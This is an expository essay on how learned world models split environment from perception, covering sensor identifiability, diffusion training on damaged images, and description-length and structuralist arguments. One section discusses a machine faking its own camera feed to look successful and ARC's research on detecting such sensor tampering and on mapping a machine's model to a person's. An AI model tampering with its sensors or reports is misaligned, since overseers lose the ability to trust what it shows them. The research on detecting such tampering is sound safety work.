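### What a fixed sensor never touches

Noise slightly distorts every part of a signal, while an incomplete sensor omits some parts entirely. Tachella and colleagues study linear sensors, y = Ax, where the signal x has n numbers, the reading y has only m < n, and A is a known matrix. The *nullspace* of A is the set of every signal that A maps to zero. If A is a mask that hides the right half of every photograph, the nullspace contains every possible right half, paired with a left half of zeros.

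One such sensor provides no information about its nullspace, however many photographs it takes. If a method reconstructs x from y, we can add any picture from the nullspace to each reconstruction, and the results will still fit all the readings. Tachella and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the learner needs complete signals to learn what signals look like, but can't complete them without already knowing that.

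Sensors with different nullspaces can together reveal structure that each one hides. Suppose all the signals lie on the line in three dimensions where the three coordinates are equal. A sensor that measures only the first two coordinates shows that they always match, which confines the signals to a plane. Another that measures only the last two shows that those also match. Together, these constraints leave only the line, even if no individual signal is measured by both sensors.

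For arbitrary distributions, however, no finite number of incomplete linear sensors is enough, because each one fixes the characteristic function only on a lower-dimensional slice. The theorems therefore assume that the signals form a set of low dimension k. With G different sensors, identification is impossible unless m ≥ n/G, since otherwise the sensors together miss something. For almost every choice of sensors, it is possible if

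m > k + n/G

The two-pixel example narrowly fails this second condition. A finite set of states has dimension k = 0, there are n = 2 pixels, and G = 2 sensors report m = 1 number each. The condition fails because 1 is not greater than 0 + 2/2. Adding the sensor that reports how many pixels are on raises G to 3, which satisfies the condition.

Tachella and colleagues tested the condition on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and an estimated dimension of 12. With 40 sensors, each reporting random weighted sums of the pixels, the formula requires at least 32 sums per image. They trained networks on 100 sums per image, without any complete images. A network with a narrow middle layer, which forces its output to be low-dimensional, reached a reconstruction quality of 21.4 decibels. A similar network with a shortcut around that layer reached only 10.3, barely better than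 the 10.0 from linear inversion without any learning. This supports the claim that good reconstruction depends on the assumption of low dimension.

### Borrowing views from symmetry

A learner with only one sensor can sometimes get the effect of several by assuming a symmetry. Suppose a camera has a dead patch in the middle, and any picture shifted sideways is also a possible picture. When the camera views a shifted picture, the patch hides the same part of the scene that a patch shifted the opposite way would hide in the original. The learner therefore has as many virtual sensors as there are shifts.

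The size of the benefit depends on the symmetry. For one-dimensional signals with n = 100 and k = 5, the theorem guarantees identification from 13 numbers per reading if the set of signals is unchanged by shifts (wrapping around at the ends), but requires 62 if its only symmetry is mirror reflection. In a test with shifted MNIST digits, a network trained only on incomplete readings did as well as one trained on complete images once m exceeded about 7% of n. The network failed at every m when the symmetry was not built into its training.

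Some combinations of sensor and symmetry don't help. Blurring a shifted picture gives the same result as shifting the blurred picture, so every virtual sensor loses the same fine detail. Tachella and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the sensor commutes with the symmetry in this way. Rotations can help where shifts don't, as in medical scanners that measure only some of an image's frequencies, provided the pattern of measured frequencies isn't circular.

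The symmetry is also an assumption about the world, and it may be impossible to check from the readings. A learner that assumes street scenes are equally plausible at every angle could fill a gap with an upside-down car. The theorems also cover only what infinite data determines, not how many readings a learner needs.

### Training image generators on damaged images

In 2018, Bora, Price and Dimakis introduced AmbientGAN, which applies these ideas to training image generators. An ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces images and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. AmbientGAN first damages each generated image with a simulation of the sensor, so that damaged fakes are compared with damaged real images. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) describes the simulated measurement process as known and notes that recovery depends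 on whether that process makes the clean distribution identifiable. For the two pixels it doesn't, because a generator that always makes them match and one that makes them independent would both produce damaged images that the second network couldn't distinguish from real ones.

In *Unsupervised Learning From Incomplete Measurements for Inverse Problems* (2022), Tachella and colleagues write that AmbientGAN's guarantee for incomplete linear measurements requires infinitely many different sensors, which no practical system has. They add that adversarial training can suffer from mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

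Later work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. Ambient Diffusion (2023) trains such a model on images with missing pixels by hiding more of them and training the model to predict every pixel in the original reading. The input doesn't show which gaps are original, so the model has to learn to make good predictions for all of them. The method again requires a known linear measurement process, and it depends on pixels sometimes appearing together. DiffEM (2025) tests masks that hide each pixel independently with a probability as high as 0.9. At that level, any given pair of pixels is visible in only 1% of the images, but a large data set still contains many such images. DiffEM alternates between completing the images with its current model and retraining the model on the completed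 images. On masked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it outperformed Ambient Diffusion on all four measures of quality.

If partial views never contain some essential information, adding more of them won't supply it. *Bootstrapping Diffusion* (2025) studies this case and adds a complementary set of full-resolution images, which serve the same purpose as the frames that show both pixels.

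### How much is a noisy image worth?

For Gaussian noise of a known level, a 2024 extension of Ambient Diffusion called *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* was the first method with a proof that it samples from the exact clean distribution, given infinite noisy data. It adds further noise and trains the model to remove only what was added. If the original noise has variance s² and the total has variance t², the estimate of the clean image is

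[t² × (estimate of the original noisy image) − s² × (present image)] / (t² − s²)

In the example with readings of variance 4, let s² = 1 and add noise of variance 1, so that t² = 2. The best estimate of the original reading is 4/5 of the noisier value, and the formula gives 2 × 4/5 − 1 = 3/5 of that value for the signal. This is correct because the signal has variance 3 out of a total of 5. As before, a wrong s² would lead to a different signal with no sign of an error.

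Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis trained more than 80 models for *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024) to measure how well this guarantee holds on real data sets. They added Gaussian noise of known size to CIFAR-10 (60,000 images), CelebA-HQ (30,000 faces) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million images). The scores below are FIDs for noise with standard deviation 0.2. FID compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

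| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All images, noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| Only a clean tenth of the images | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| A clean tenth, the rest noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Noisy images alone gave poor results even on ImageNet, although quality dropped less there, which would fit with the guarantee holding only for enormous amounts of data. On CIFAR-10, replacing 1% of the noisy images with clean ones improved the score from 11.93 to 3.53.

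Daras and colleagues explain this by noting that noise destroys fine texture first and leaves large shapes visible, so the model can learn shapes from the noisy images and texture from the clean ones. They also suggest that FID penalizes errors in texture less than errors in structure. The good scores therefore don't establish that training on the mixture recovers the clean distribution in full detail.

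They also compare mixtures of clean and noisy images to measure how much a noisy image is worth. On CIFAR-10, training on 90% of the clean images gave a better score than training on a mix of 30% clean and 70% noisy images. If a noisy image is worth c clean ones, then 0.9 ≥ 0.3 + 0.7c, so c is at most 6/7. From many such comparisons, they estimate that one clean image is worth between 1.5 and 1.75 noisy ones at this noise level, on all three data sets. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a clean ImageNet image is worth about 1.13 to 1.17 noisy ones.

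These figures apply only to mixtures with at least 10% clean images. Their theory for a simpler problem, locating the centres of k clusters in noisy data, suggests how much the value of noisy samples falls without clean ones. A sample with noise σ counts for 1/σ⁴ of one with noise 1 when the learner is finding the few dimensions in which the centres differ, but for only 1/σ^(4k−2) when it is locating the centres within those dimensions. With σ = 2 and five clusters, a noisy sample counts for 1/16 in the first task and 1/262,144 in the second.

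### How much must the learner know about the damage?

Daras and colleagues studied only Gaussian noise of known size, and note that real corruption may be more complex or unknown. Two papers from 2025 relax this assumption. *Generative Modeling from Black-box Corruptions via Self-Consistent Stochastic Interpolants* needs no formula for the damage, only a simulator that takes a clean image and returns a damaged one. *SFBD-OMNI* also assumes such a simulator, uses a limited number of clean samples, and shows which kinds of damage leave the clean distribution identifiable.

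*Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) doesn't require knowing how the damage arises, but someone has to label each image as clean or damaged. Enough added noise makes a blurred photograph and a sharp one nearly indistinguishable, so a damaged image can safely help to train the model at high noise levels. *SFBD-OMNI* points out that the added noise also hides some of the useful signal, and that a simulator of the damage makes the extra noise unnecessary.

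A simulator still relies on an assumption about the sensor, and the damaged images alone may not be enough to test it. If the readings have variance 4 and the real noise has variance 1, the true signal has variance 3. But a model trained with a simulator that adds noise of variance 2 would infer a signal of variance 2 and still reproduce the readings perfectly. A few hundred clean readings would reveal the mistake, because their variance would be close to 3. A handful would not be enough, since their variance could easily be nearer 2.

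## What it takes to divide a model into environment and perception

A simulator of sensor damage is a perception model that a person wrote in advance and kept separate from the images. A learner that learns everything from its own sensor readings starts without that separation and can learn to predict well without creating it.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an idealized predictor of this kind in *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assigns a starting weight to every program that could be generating its readings, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. If a program starts with weight π, the predictor's total loss never exceeds that program's loss by more than log₂(1/π) bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits, however long the data runs. But the guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant warn that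 if none of the programs is the true source of the readings, the predictor's estimates of hidden variables may be bad and it may get the causal structure wrong.

Even a correct program doesn't need to have a separate part for the sensor. A program that generates camera images might simulate how the objects move, trace the light, bend it through a lens, count the photons that reach a chip and compress the file. We can call everything after the first step "the sensor", or only the last step, and the images will be the same.

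We can also rewrite any accurate predictor in two extreme ways. In the first, the state is the complete record of actions and readings, as in the full-history transducer, and a transparent sensor reports the latest reading. In the second, the world is trivial, and its state is a growing list of actions and random numbers. The transition law only adds to the list, and the sensor function computes the reading from the whole list, so everything about carts and rails is in the sensor. Both versions give the same predictions as the original for every sequence of actions.

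### Cai and the coloured tiles

Rob Bensinger's example in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* falls between these extremes. An imaginary program called Cai receives colours in groups of four:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai has to predict the next group. It assumes that it is the black middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is white, black or gray, and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

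Hypothesis A has a simple link from tiles to colours: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and gray on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. Hypothesis B keeps only the exchange rule, but in its link a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

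A and B explain the third group differently. In A, the northern tile really has turned black. In B, it is gray, and Cai misperceives it. Bensinger notes that A and B predict different futures. If we apply the rules to find the next group, A predicts cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta, while B predicts cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta. The western colour differs because in B the gray shade has spread through the northern tile and the upper-left corner to the west. In A, the northern tile was black when the gray would have spread through it, so the gray never got past it.

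One more group would therefore be enough to choose between A and B. Like the slow rail and the bent lens, they fit the same data only for a while. Cai can't rule out every rival this way, because relabelling the tiles gives other hypotheses that always make the same predictions.

Bensinger's point is that a model can shift complexity between the physics and the link, and can put too much in either. If the link can be arbitrarily complex, the universe could be a single apricot whose atoms each have their own connection to some complex experience, which is the trivial world. If the link must be as simple as possible, we get a world made of objects shaped exactly like Cai's experiences, which is the case of the transparent sensor.

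### Does the shortest description settle the split?

A natural approach is to choose the transition law and sensor function whose combined description is shortest. We write both as a computer program and count its bits, plus the bits needed to specify any outcomes the program leaves to chance. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

This eliminates some needless complications. In the squaring sensor example, World A is slightly shorter to describe than World B, because World B's transition law has to take a square root and square again at every push.

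Unfortunately, the difference stays small when the sensor gets more complicated. Suppose the sensor is a fisheye lens with hundreds of parameters. The version with a transparent sensor needs a law that undoes the lens, moves the cart and applies the lens again. The law can undo the lens by searching for the state that would produce the current reading, which takes the same few lines of code for any lens. The lens formula still appears only once, although it is now part of the "physics".

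Any pair of transition law and sensor function can be run as a predictor, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest predictor. The two extremes, a transparent sensor and a trivial world, each consist of that predictor plus a short, fixed piece of code, so they are always close to the minimum. If the natural description has 600 bits of physics and 400 bits of sensor, each extreme also needs about 1,000 bits. Description length therefore determines the total size of the model but not how to divide it between environment and perception.

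Weighting the two parts differently doesn't help. If each bit of physics counts double, the natural description has a weighted length of 1,600, while the description with the trivial world stays at about 1,000 because it has almost no physics. If each bit of sensor counts double, the natural description has a weighted length of 1,400, and the description with the transparent sensor is shorter.

### The same problem with goals and plans

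*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a very similar problem in a different field. An observer tries to infer a person's values from their actions. To do this, the observer has to divide the person's *policy*, the rule that gives an action for every situation, into a reward function R and a planner p. R describes what the person wants, and p, which includes all the person's biases, turns those wants into actions. The pair fits if p(R) is the policy.

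They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. This still leaves at least three absurd pairs that fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless of the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three are within a small constant of the shortest description. Their proof works like the argument about sensors. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits, then build the absurd pairs from the policy with a little extra code. They also show that if (p, R) fits, so does a pair with the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back. The two pairs have nearly the same complexity, but an assistant that pursued the reversed reward would work against the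 person while predicting everything they did.

All of this depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to encode the sensible pair as the single digit 0 and make every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, have short programs. The argument about sensors needs a similar condition.

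They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because judgements about irrationality include so much detail. For example, one would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the analogy is weaker, because a short theory of optics and a short theory of motion may well be the shortest way to predict a camera's images. In that case, the correct division is roughly as short as the extremes. It would be longer if it had to include facts that don't affect the readings, such as the temperature of the pump's bearing.

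The missing information is also different. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, and that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake. Whether a lens bends light is a factual question, which a technician can check by unscrewing the lens and looking through it at a ruler.

But this experiment doesn't refute the two extremes, because unscrewing a lens is just another action, and both extremes fit the results of every action. We still need a reason to call one part of a predictor the sensor.

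### Changing one part and keeping the other

One reason is that some parts can change separately. Suppose a laboratory has three lenses and four rails, and the cart runs on each rail in front of each lens. A model with the usual division covers these twelve combinations with seven parts: three sensor functions and four transition laws.

With a transparent sensor, the transition law describes movements in the image. A new lens changes all of those movements, so the model needs a new law even though the cart and rail have not changed. We can reject this extreme by requiring that *the laws of the world stay the same when the sensor changes*.

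The trivial world easily meets this requirement, since its only law is to add entries to a list. But when somebody greases the rail, that law stays the same, so the model has to change its "sensor" even though the camera is untouched. To exclude the trivial world, we need the opposite requirement, that *the sensor function stays the same when the world changes*.

A model that meets both can predict combinations that the learner has never seen. If the learner has data from all four rails through the first lens, and from the first rail through the other two lenses, it can often predict the remaining six combinations. This requires the first rail to have some landmark, such as a stop at one end. On a long featureless rail, the learner can't determine whether a new lens shifts the picture sideways, so it can't predict where a slippery patch on another rail will appear through that lens. The learner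 can still relabel the states consistently across all lenses and rails, but this doesn't affect the predictions.

These requirements depend on knowing or assuming what kind of change has occurred. If the images suddenly look different and the learner isn't told why, it could attribute the difference to either a new lens or a new rail. Some changes affect both the environment and perception. Nightfall, for example, darkens a street and makes the camera noisier.

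The division can also depend on which changes are possible. Suppose a camera looks through a tinted window. If people move the camera from room to room, the tint belongs to the environment, because it stays behind. If the camera and window are sealed in one housing and always move together, it is more useful to treat the tint as part of the sensor. If nothing ever moves, neither requirement determines where the tint belongs.

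### The sensor is part of the world

So far the sensor has been a function outside the world that somebody occasionally replaces. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) argues that a learner with only this kind of model will misunderstand its situation. He describes two computers, Alice and Everett, that take turns sending each other a 0 or a 1. Alice stands for the learner and Everett for everything else. She starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her digit, or reverses it. If she sends 1 and receives 1, only "always sends 1" and "copies" remain, each with probability one half.

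Alice could have billions of hypotheses like these and still have none in which Everett erases her memory or smashes her with an anvil, because she models Everett only as a source of digits. Bensinger calls this assumption *Cartesian*, after Descartes, who thought that mind and body were separate. Real robots need to consider events that could damage them. A robot that knows which part of its body is its camera can work out that it will have less information to act on if the camera breaks, and that it should therefore protect the camera.

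A reader's comment on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes a case where the usual notation fails. The commenter writes the learner's input as f(S(t)), where S(t) is the state of the whole universe at time t, and f finds the learner's machine in that state and returns the machine's input. If an action would destroy the machine, the model can still compute S(t) after the action, but there is no machine for f to find.

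This suggests a third requirement, that the hidden state z should include the sensor and the ordinary laws of the environment should apply to it. The state then includes a lens's position, its temperature and any cracks, and a thermometer drifts because it ages like other objects. Most of the old sensor function moves into the transition law, leaving a short rule that connects the physical state of the device to the learner's data, for example that a high voltage counts as a 1. Bensinger doubts that a learner could ever do without a rule of this kind.

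The laws here differ from those of the transparent sensor, although the two cases may look alike. These laws describe glass and light, and the law of refraction applies to windows and puddles as well as to the lens. The learner describes refraction once and uses it everywhere, which can shorten the total description. The transparent sensor gets no such benefit because its laws describe only the images from one particular camera.

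Including the sensor also creates a problem, because the learner's hardware is part of the world and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a model can't contain every detail of the machine that stores it. They consider an agent that keeps three things separate: what it knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They aren't sure that this is the right structure, and doubt that babies learn this way.

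### Did it happen, or did someone alter the sensor?

When the sensor is itself an object in the environment, the same reading can arise in two different ways. A camera feed may show a cat in the room because there is one, or because someone has replaced the feed with a recording. This matters if a machine chooses its actions by predicting what the feed will show, since faking the picture may be easier than finding a cat.

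The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked whether we could tell these cases apart by looking at the computation inside the predictor. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and a *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Two sensors sit 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Scientists who know nothing about the grid notice that sensor B often fires exactly 100 steps after sensor A. Each sensor fires in 0.1% of steps, so this would happen by chance in 0.0001% of steps, but they see it in 0.01%.

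The scientists train a model that turns random bits into sensor readings. Suppose it internally fills a grid with the bits, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the resulting sensor readings. Formally, this is like the trivial world, with random bits as the state and one long function as the sensor. But that function contains gliders, and ARC's idea is to find them by looking for an explanation of the correlation. The explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear and nothing gets in their way. In a new case, one checks whether these steps occurred in the computation. They didn't if one glider passed A and a different one passed B.

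The method tends to reject too much. A glider from an unusual source, such as a pattern that keeps producing gliders, doesn't fit an explanation in which gliders appear at the start. ARC suggested looking for the *latest common cause* of the two readings, which would pick out the glider and ignore its origin, but wasn't sure this would work.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers how the whole approach could fail. Its best example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers fail quickly, but Carmichael numbers pass for every a even though they aren't prime. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

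A number can pass the Fermat test for the normal reason or because of a special coincidence, just as a camera can show a cat for either kind of reason. A predictor that contains only the Fermat test has no step where the two cases differ. The Rabin–Miller test is better because it uses the fact that, in arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves the remainder 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime. But there is no obvious way to derive this test automatically from Fermat's, and mathematicians didn't have such tests until the 1970s.

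ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knows how to distinguish efficiently. Even so, the author gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to use for detecting altered sensors. Other approaches include adding so many sensors that faking all of them is harder than producing the real event.

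### Matching two world models

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has posed a related problem in which a person and a machine watch the same video, but their models divide the world differently. The person's model contains objects such as cats and cameras, while the machine's contains states of some other kind. To answer the person's questions, the machine needs a map c from its own states to the person's.

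The machine could instead use its own state to generate the video, and then work out what a person would conclude from watching it. This indirect map, c*, needs only the two models, with no separate dictionary between them, so it may well be simpler than c. The two maps agree whenever the video shows what is there. When somebody has faked the video, c gives "no cat, faked camera" but c* gives "cat". Training on cases where the person's answers are right can't distinguish the two maps, and a preference for simpler maps may favour c*, which is the wrong one.

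Christiano considered using the way states respond to changes. If someone turns the camera slightly, applying that change in the machine's model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then applying it in the person's model. This means c(f′(s, t)) = f(c(s), t), where s is the machine's state, t is the change, c is the translation, and f′ and f describe the change's effect in the machine's and the person's models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's condition for a faithful model has the same form. The indirect map tends to violate it near a fake. If the recording covers only most of the screen, the person concludes something completely different, although the machine's state has hardly changed. The difficulty is learning f′ in the machine's own terms without relying on the shortcut.

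### What would make a division correct?

These methods try to find the correct division, but people disagree about what makes a division correct. A *realist* holds that the lens and the rail exist, and that a division is correct if its parts correspond to them, even if no reading could reveal this. An *instrumentalist* sees a model as a tool for prediction, and so considers two models equally correct if they always predict the same readings. An instrumentalist can still prefer a model that separates lenses from rails, because it can predict the readings from new combinations of them.

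*Structuralism*, which Bertrand Russell defended in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), is a position in between. Votsis explains in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism* that Russell thought we have direct access only to our perceptions, which come at the end of causal chains. On this view, we can infer how the causes of our perceptions are arranged, but not what they are like in themselves. For example, if we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch. This view seems to suit a learner that can recover hidden states only up to a relabelling, since relabelling preserves how the states are related.

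The mathematician Max Newman found a serious problem with this view in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members always correspond to related members. A group of people and a diagram of dots have the same structure if lines join exactly those dots whose people know each other. But if we may choose the relation freely, any collection with the right number of members can have any structure. Suppose a learner concludes only that the world contains four things that some relation arranges in a circle. Four spoons in a drawer would make this true, because we can declare which spoons count as "next" to each other. The learner has discovered only that there are at least four things.

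Newman argues that counting only real relations, and not arbitrary lists of pairs, would not help, because real relations are easy to find too. For example, "has a name from a different alphabet" relates an object called *a* to three others called α, β and γ, but does not relate those three to each other. He also rejects counting only *important* relations, because he sees no way to compare their importance when we know only which things they connect. He concludes that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggests causal proximity, meaning roughly that two events happen next to each other. He admits that this weakens Russell's position, because if we can know one such thing directly, we may be able to know others.

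Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman hasn't shown structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, offers a reading on which we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, and argues that this knowledge is far from trivial. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes ranking theories by their origin, so that a relation constructed from an earlier theory counts for less than the original. The transparent sensor and the trivial world would both rank low by that standard, since we built them from a predictor that already worked.

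A learner is in a better position than Newman's example suggests, because it knows its own readings and actions. The claim that some hidden states and laws produce these readings after these actions can be wrong. But the trivial world would make it true whenever the predictions are right, so the claim adds little to the predictions. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) raises this objection to structuralism in general, arguing that structuralism hardly differs from constructive empiricism, the view that a theory needs to be right only about what we can observe.

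To claim more than this, the learner needs an independent way to connect part of its model to part of the world, as Newman said. The requirements about lenses and rails depend on such a connection, because somebody has to know that the change was in the lens.

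## Learning the division from control, several sensors and sensor faults

A robot usually isn't told whether a change in its data came from the environment or from a sensor, so it has to look for clues in the data itself. Its actions affect some things and not others, two different sensors rarely distort the world in the same way, and a broken sensor often produces readings that differ from a good world model's predictions. Algorithms use each of these clues to separate parts of their input, although the parts don't always correspond to environment and sensor.

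### Sorting by control and reward

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain responds to the person's actions and affects the goal. The moving curtain also scares away a bird outside, but the bird doesn't affect the goal. The weather affects the goal, but the person can't change it. A distant plane neither responds to the person nor affects the goal. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with states, actions, a transition law and a numerical reward, so we can sort everything in it the same way, by whether actions can change it and whether it matters for the reward.

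The version of the method that they tested splits the hidden state into a core c and a background b:

c′ ~ T_c(c, a)

b′ ~ T_b(b)

reward = r_c(c) + r_b(b)

The readings may depend on both parts. If an environment has this form, a planner can ignore b. No action changes b, and its contribution to the reward is the same whatever the learner does, so the best action never depends on it.

The same environment usually allows many such splits. Putting everything in the core is always possible, for example, but achieves nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest core. Their training objective penalizes the information c contains about the observations, as well as errors in predicting observations and rewards.

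They tested the method on a simulated desk with a robot arm, flickering lights, a shaking camera and a television playing videos. The reward depended on how green the television picture was, which the arm could change by pressing a button. The trained model put the arm, the button and the green tint in the core, and the content of the videos, the lighting and the camera's position in the background.

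They also tested the method on three simulated control tasks. The table compares its average scores with those of Dreamer, which keeps everything in one internal state. A learner with direct access to the true state scored about 910.

| Condition | Denoised MDP | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| No distractions | 801 | 849 |
| Video in the background | 598 | 228 |
| Video and a noisy sensor | 563 | 212 |
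| Video and a shaking camera | 254 | 99 |

CURL, a method that trains on randomly cropped images, scored 390 with the shaking camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that random cropping may have helped because it resembles the camera's shaking.

The split clearly helps with control, but it doesn't separate environment from perception. The background contains both the television programme, which belongs to the world, and the camera's position, which belongs to the sensor. All four combinations are possible:

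| | Responds to actions | Doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | a cup that the robot pushes | the weather |
| Sensor | a camera that the robot turns | dirt on the lens |

Control distinguishes the columns of this table, but a perception model needs the rows.

### Is the weather noise?

A learner that treats everything its actions cannot change as noise will discard real parts of the environment, such as the weather. This is safe only under certain conditions.

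Wang and colleagues argue that the person should open the curtain whatever the weather. But suppose that the reward for opening it is the brightness outside, from 0 to 1, minus 0.3 for the effort. Opening it is then worthwhile only if the brightness is above 0.3, so the person has to consider the weather. The sum r_c(c) + r_b(b) can't represent this reward, because the brightness counts only when the curtain is open. Under the formal definition, the brightness would have to go in the core, as would anything uncontrolled that influences the controlled part, such as the wind for a sailor.

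Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, reject the conclusion that only controllable, reward-relevant information matters for choosing actions. Drivers can't control the weather or the surrounding cars but must respond to both. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) makes a similar criticism. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Wang and colleagues could put the road conditions in the core. But Liu and colleagues' method, IFactor, lets uncontrolled factors influence controlled ones without merging them, and comes with a proof that its parts are identifiable.

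IFactor sorts the hidden variables into four blocks, according to whether they are controllable and whether they are relevant to reward. A variable is controllable if it depends on the latest action, given the previous state. It is relevant to reward if it affects the current reward or a later one, directly or through other variables. The theorem guarantees that a learner can recover each block up to a one-to-one transformation within the block. In driving, for example, the learner may be unable to separate the weather from the other cars, but it won't mix either of them with the speed of its own car.

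The proof assumes that the reading and the total future reward together determine the hidden state and any other influences on that reward, through a smooth invertible function. The slopes of this function must vary enough from place to place, which rules out linear functions. The proof also assumes that hidden variables influence each other only from one time step to the next, which fails if the camera records too slowly to capture causes before their effects.

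IFactor learns the blocks by adding terms to the training objective that make the controllable blocks informative about the action and the other blocks uninformative about it. It treats reward the same way. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. When they predicted each true block from its recovered counterpart and vice versa, R² was at least 0.97 every time (1 is perfect prediction).

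On images, IFactor sometimes put variables in surprising blocks. For a cart balancing a pole, it classified the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because the definition considers a single step and a push affects the pole only one step after it moves the cart. On the simulated desk, it classified the green tint as irrelevant to reward, although the reward was for making the screen green. Liu and colleagues explain that the tint adds no information about the reward if we already know that the arm is pressing the button. Both results follow from the definitions, but reading the labels in their everyday sense would lead to a misunderstanding of the model.

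### Newer methods for isolating what actions control

Several world models from 2026 build in a similar division. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) modifies LeWorldModel by splitting its internal state into a controlled part of 128 numbers and an uncontrolled part of 64. Each part has its own predictor, and only the controlled part's predictor receives the action. Two more networks learn to infer the action, one from two successive controlled parts and the other from two successive uncontrolled parts. The encoder learns to make this easy for the first network and hard for the second. The planner uses only the controlled part.

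The split model was tested on images with added coloured rectangles that slide along the edges. With two rectangles, it moved a thin two-jointed arm to its target in 48% of trials, compared with 7% for LeWorldModel and 10% for an unsplit model that learns to infer actions from its whole internal state. With 64 rectangles on a block-pushing task, the split model succeeded in 57% of trials and the unsplit action-inferring model in 27%.

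Without rectangles, LeWorldModel did better than the split model on both tasks, with 86% against 61% for the arm and 96% against 78% for the block. The split model pushed the block more successfully with two rectangles (87%) than with none (78%). Byrd and colleagues suspect that the regularizer forces both parts of the internal state to contain something, so that when nothing in the scene is uncontrollable, useful information about the block ends up in the part that the planner ignores. In support of this, they found that the controlled part contained more information about the block's position and angle after training with rectangles.

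Success on a task with a robot arm and a cube was weak evidence about perception, because the controller needed only the image of the goal. Both action-inferring models still succeeded in at least 70% of trials with 128 rectangles, but the success rate stayed the same even when the camera pointed away from the robot. On a task that required seeing the arm, with 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 3 centimetres, the split model succeeded in 53% of trials and the unsplit one in 38%.

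The rectangles never hid the task in the standard tests, and Byrd and colleagues say that the method can't cope when something does. The method also assumes that the uncontrolled part never affects the controlled part, which is false if, for example, a person working beside the robot bumps into it.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, compare the effect of each action with what happens when the learner does nothing. Their method estimates the ratio

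p(x′ | x, a) / p(x′ | x, do nothing)

An invertible sensor stretches or compresses the probability density of the next reading, but it changes the density under each action by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. For example, suppose the sensor reports z², and the next state z′ is uniform between 0 and 1 if the learner does nothing and has density 2z′ if it pushes. At z′ = 0.9, the density is 1 if it does nothing and 1.8 if it pushes, a ratio of 1.8. The sensor reports 0.81, and squaring divides both densities by the slope of z² at z = 0.9, which is also 1.8. They become about 0.56 and 1, so the ratio is still 1.8.

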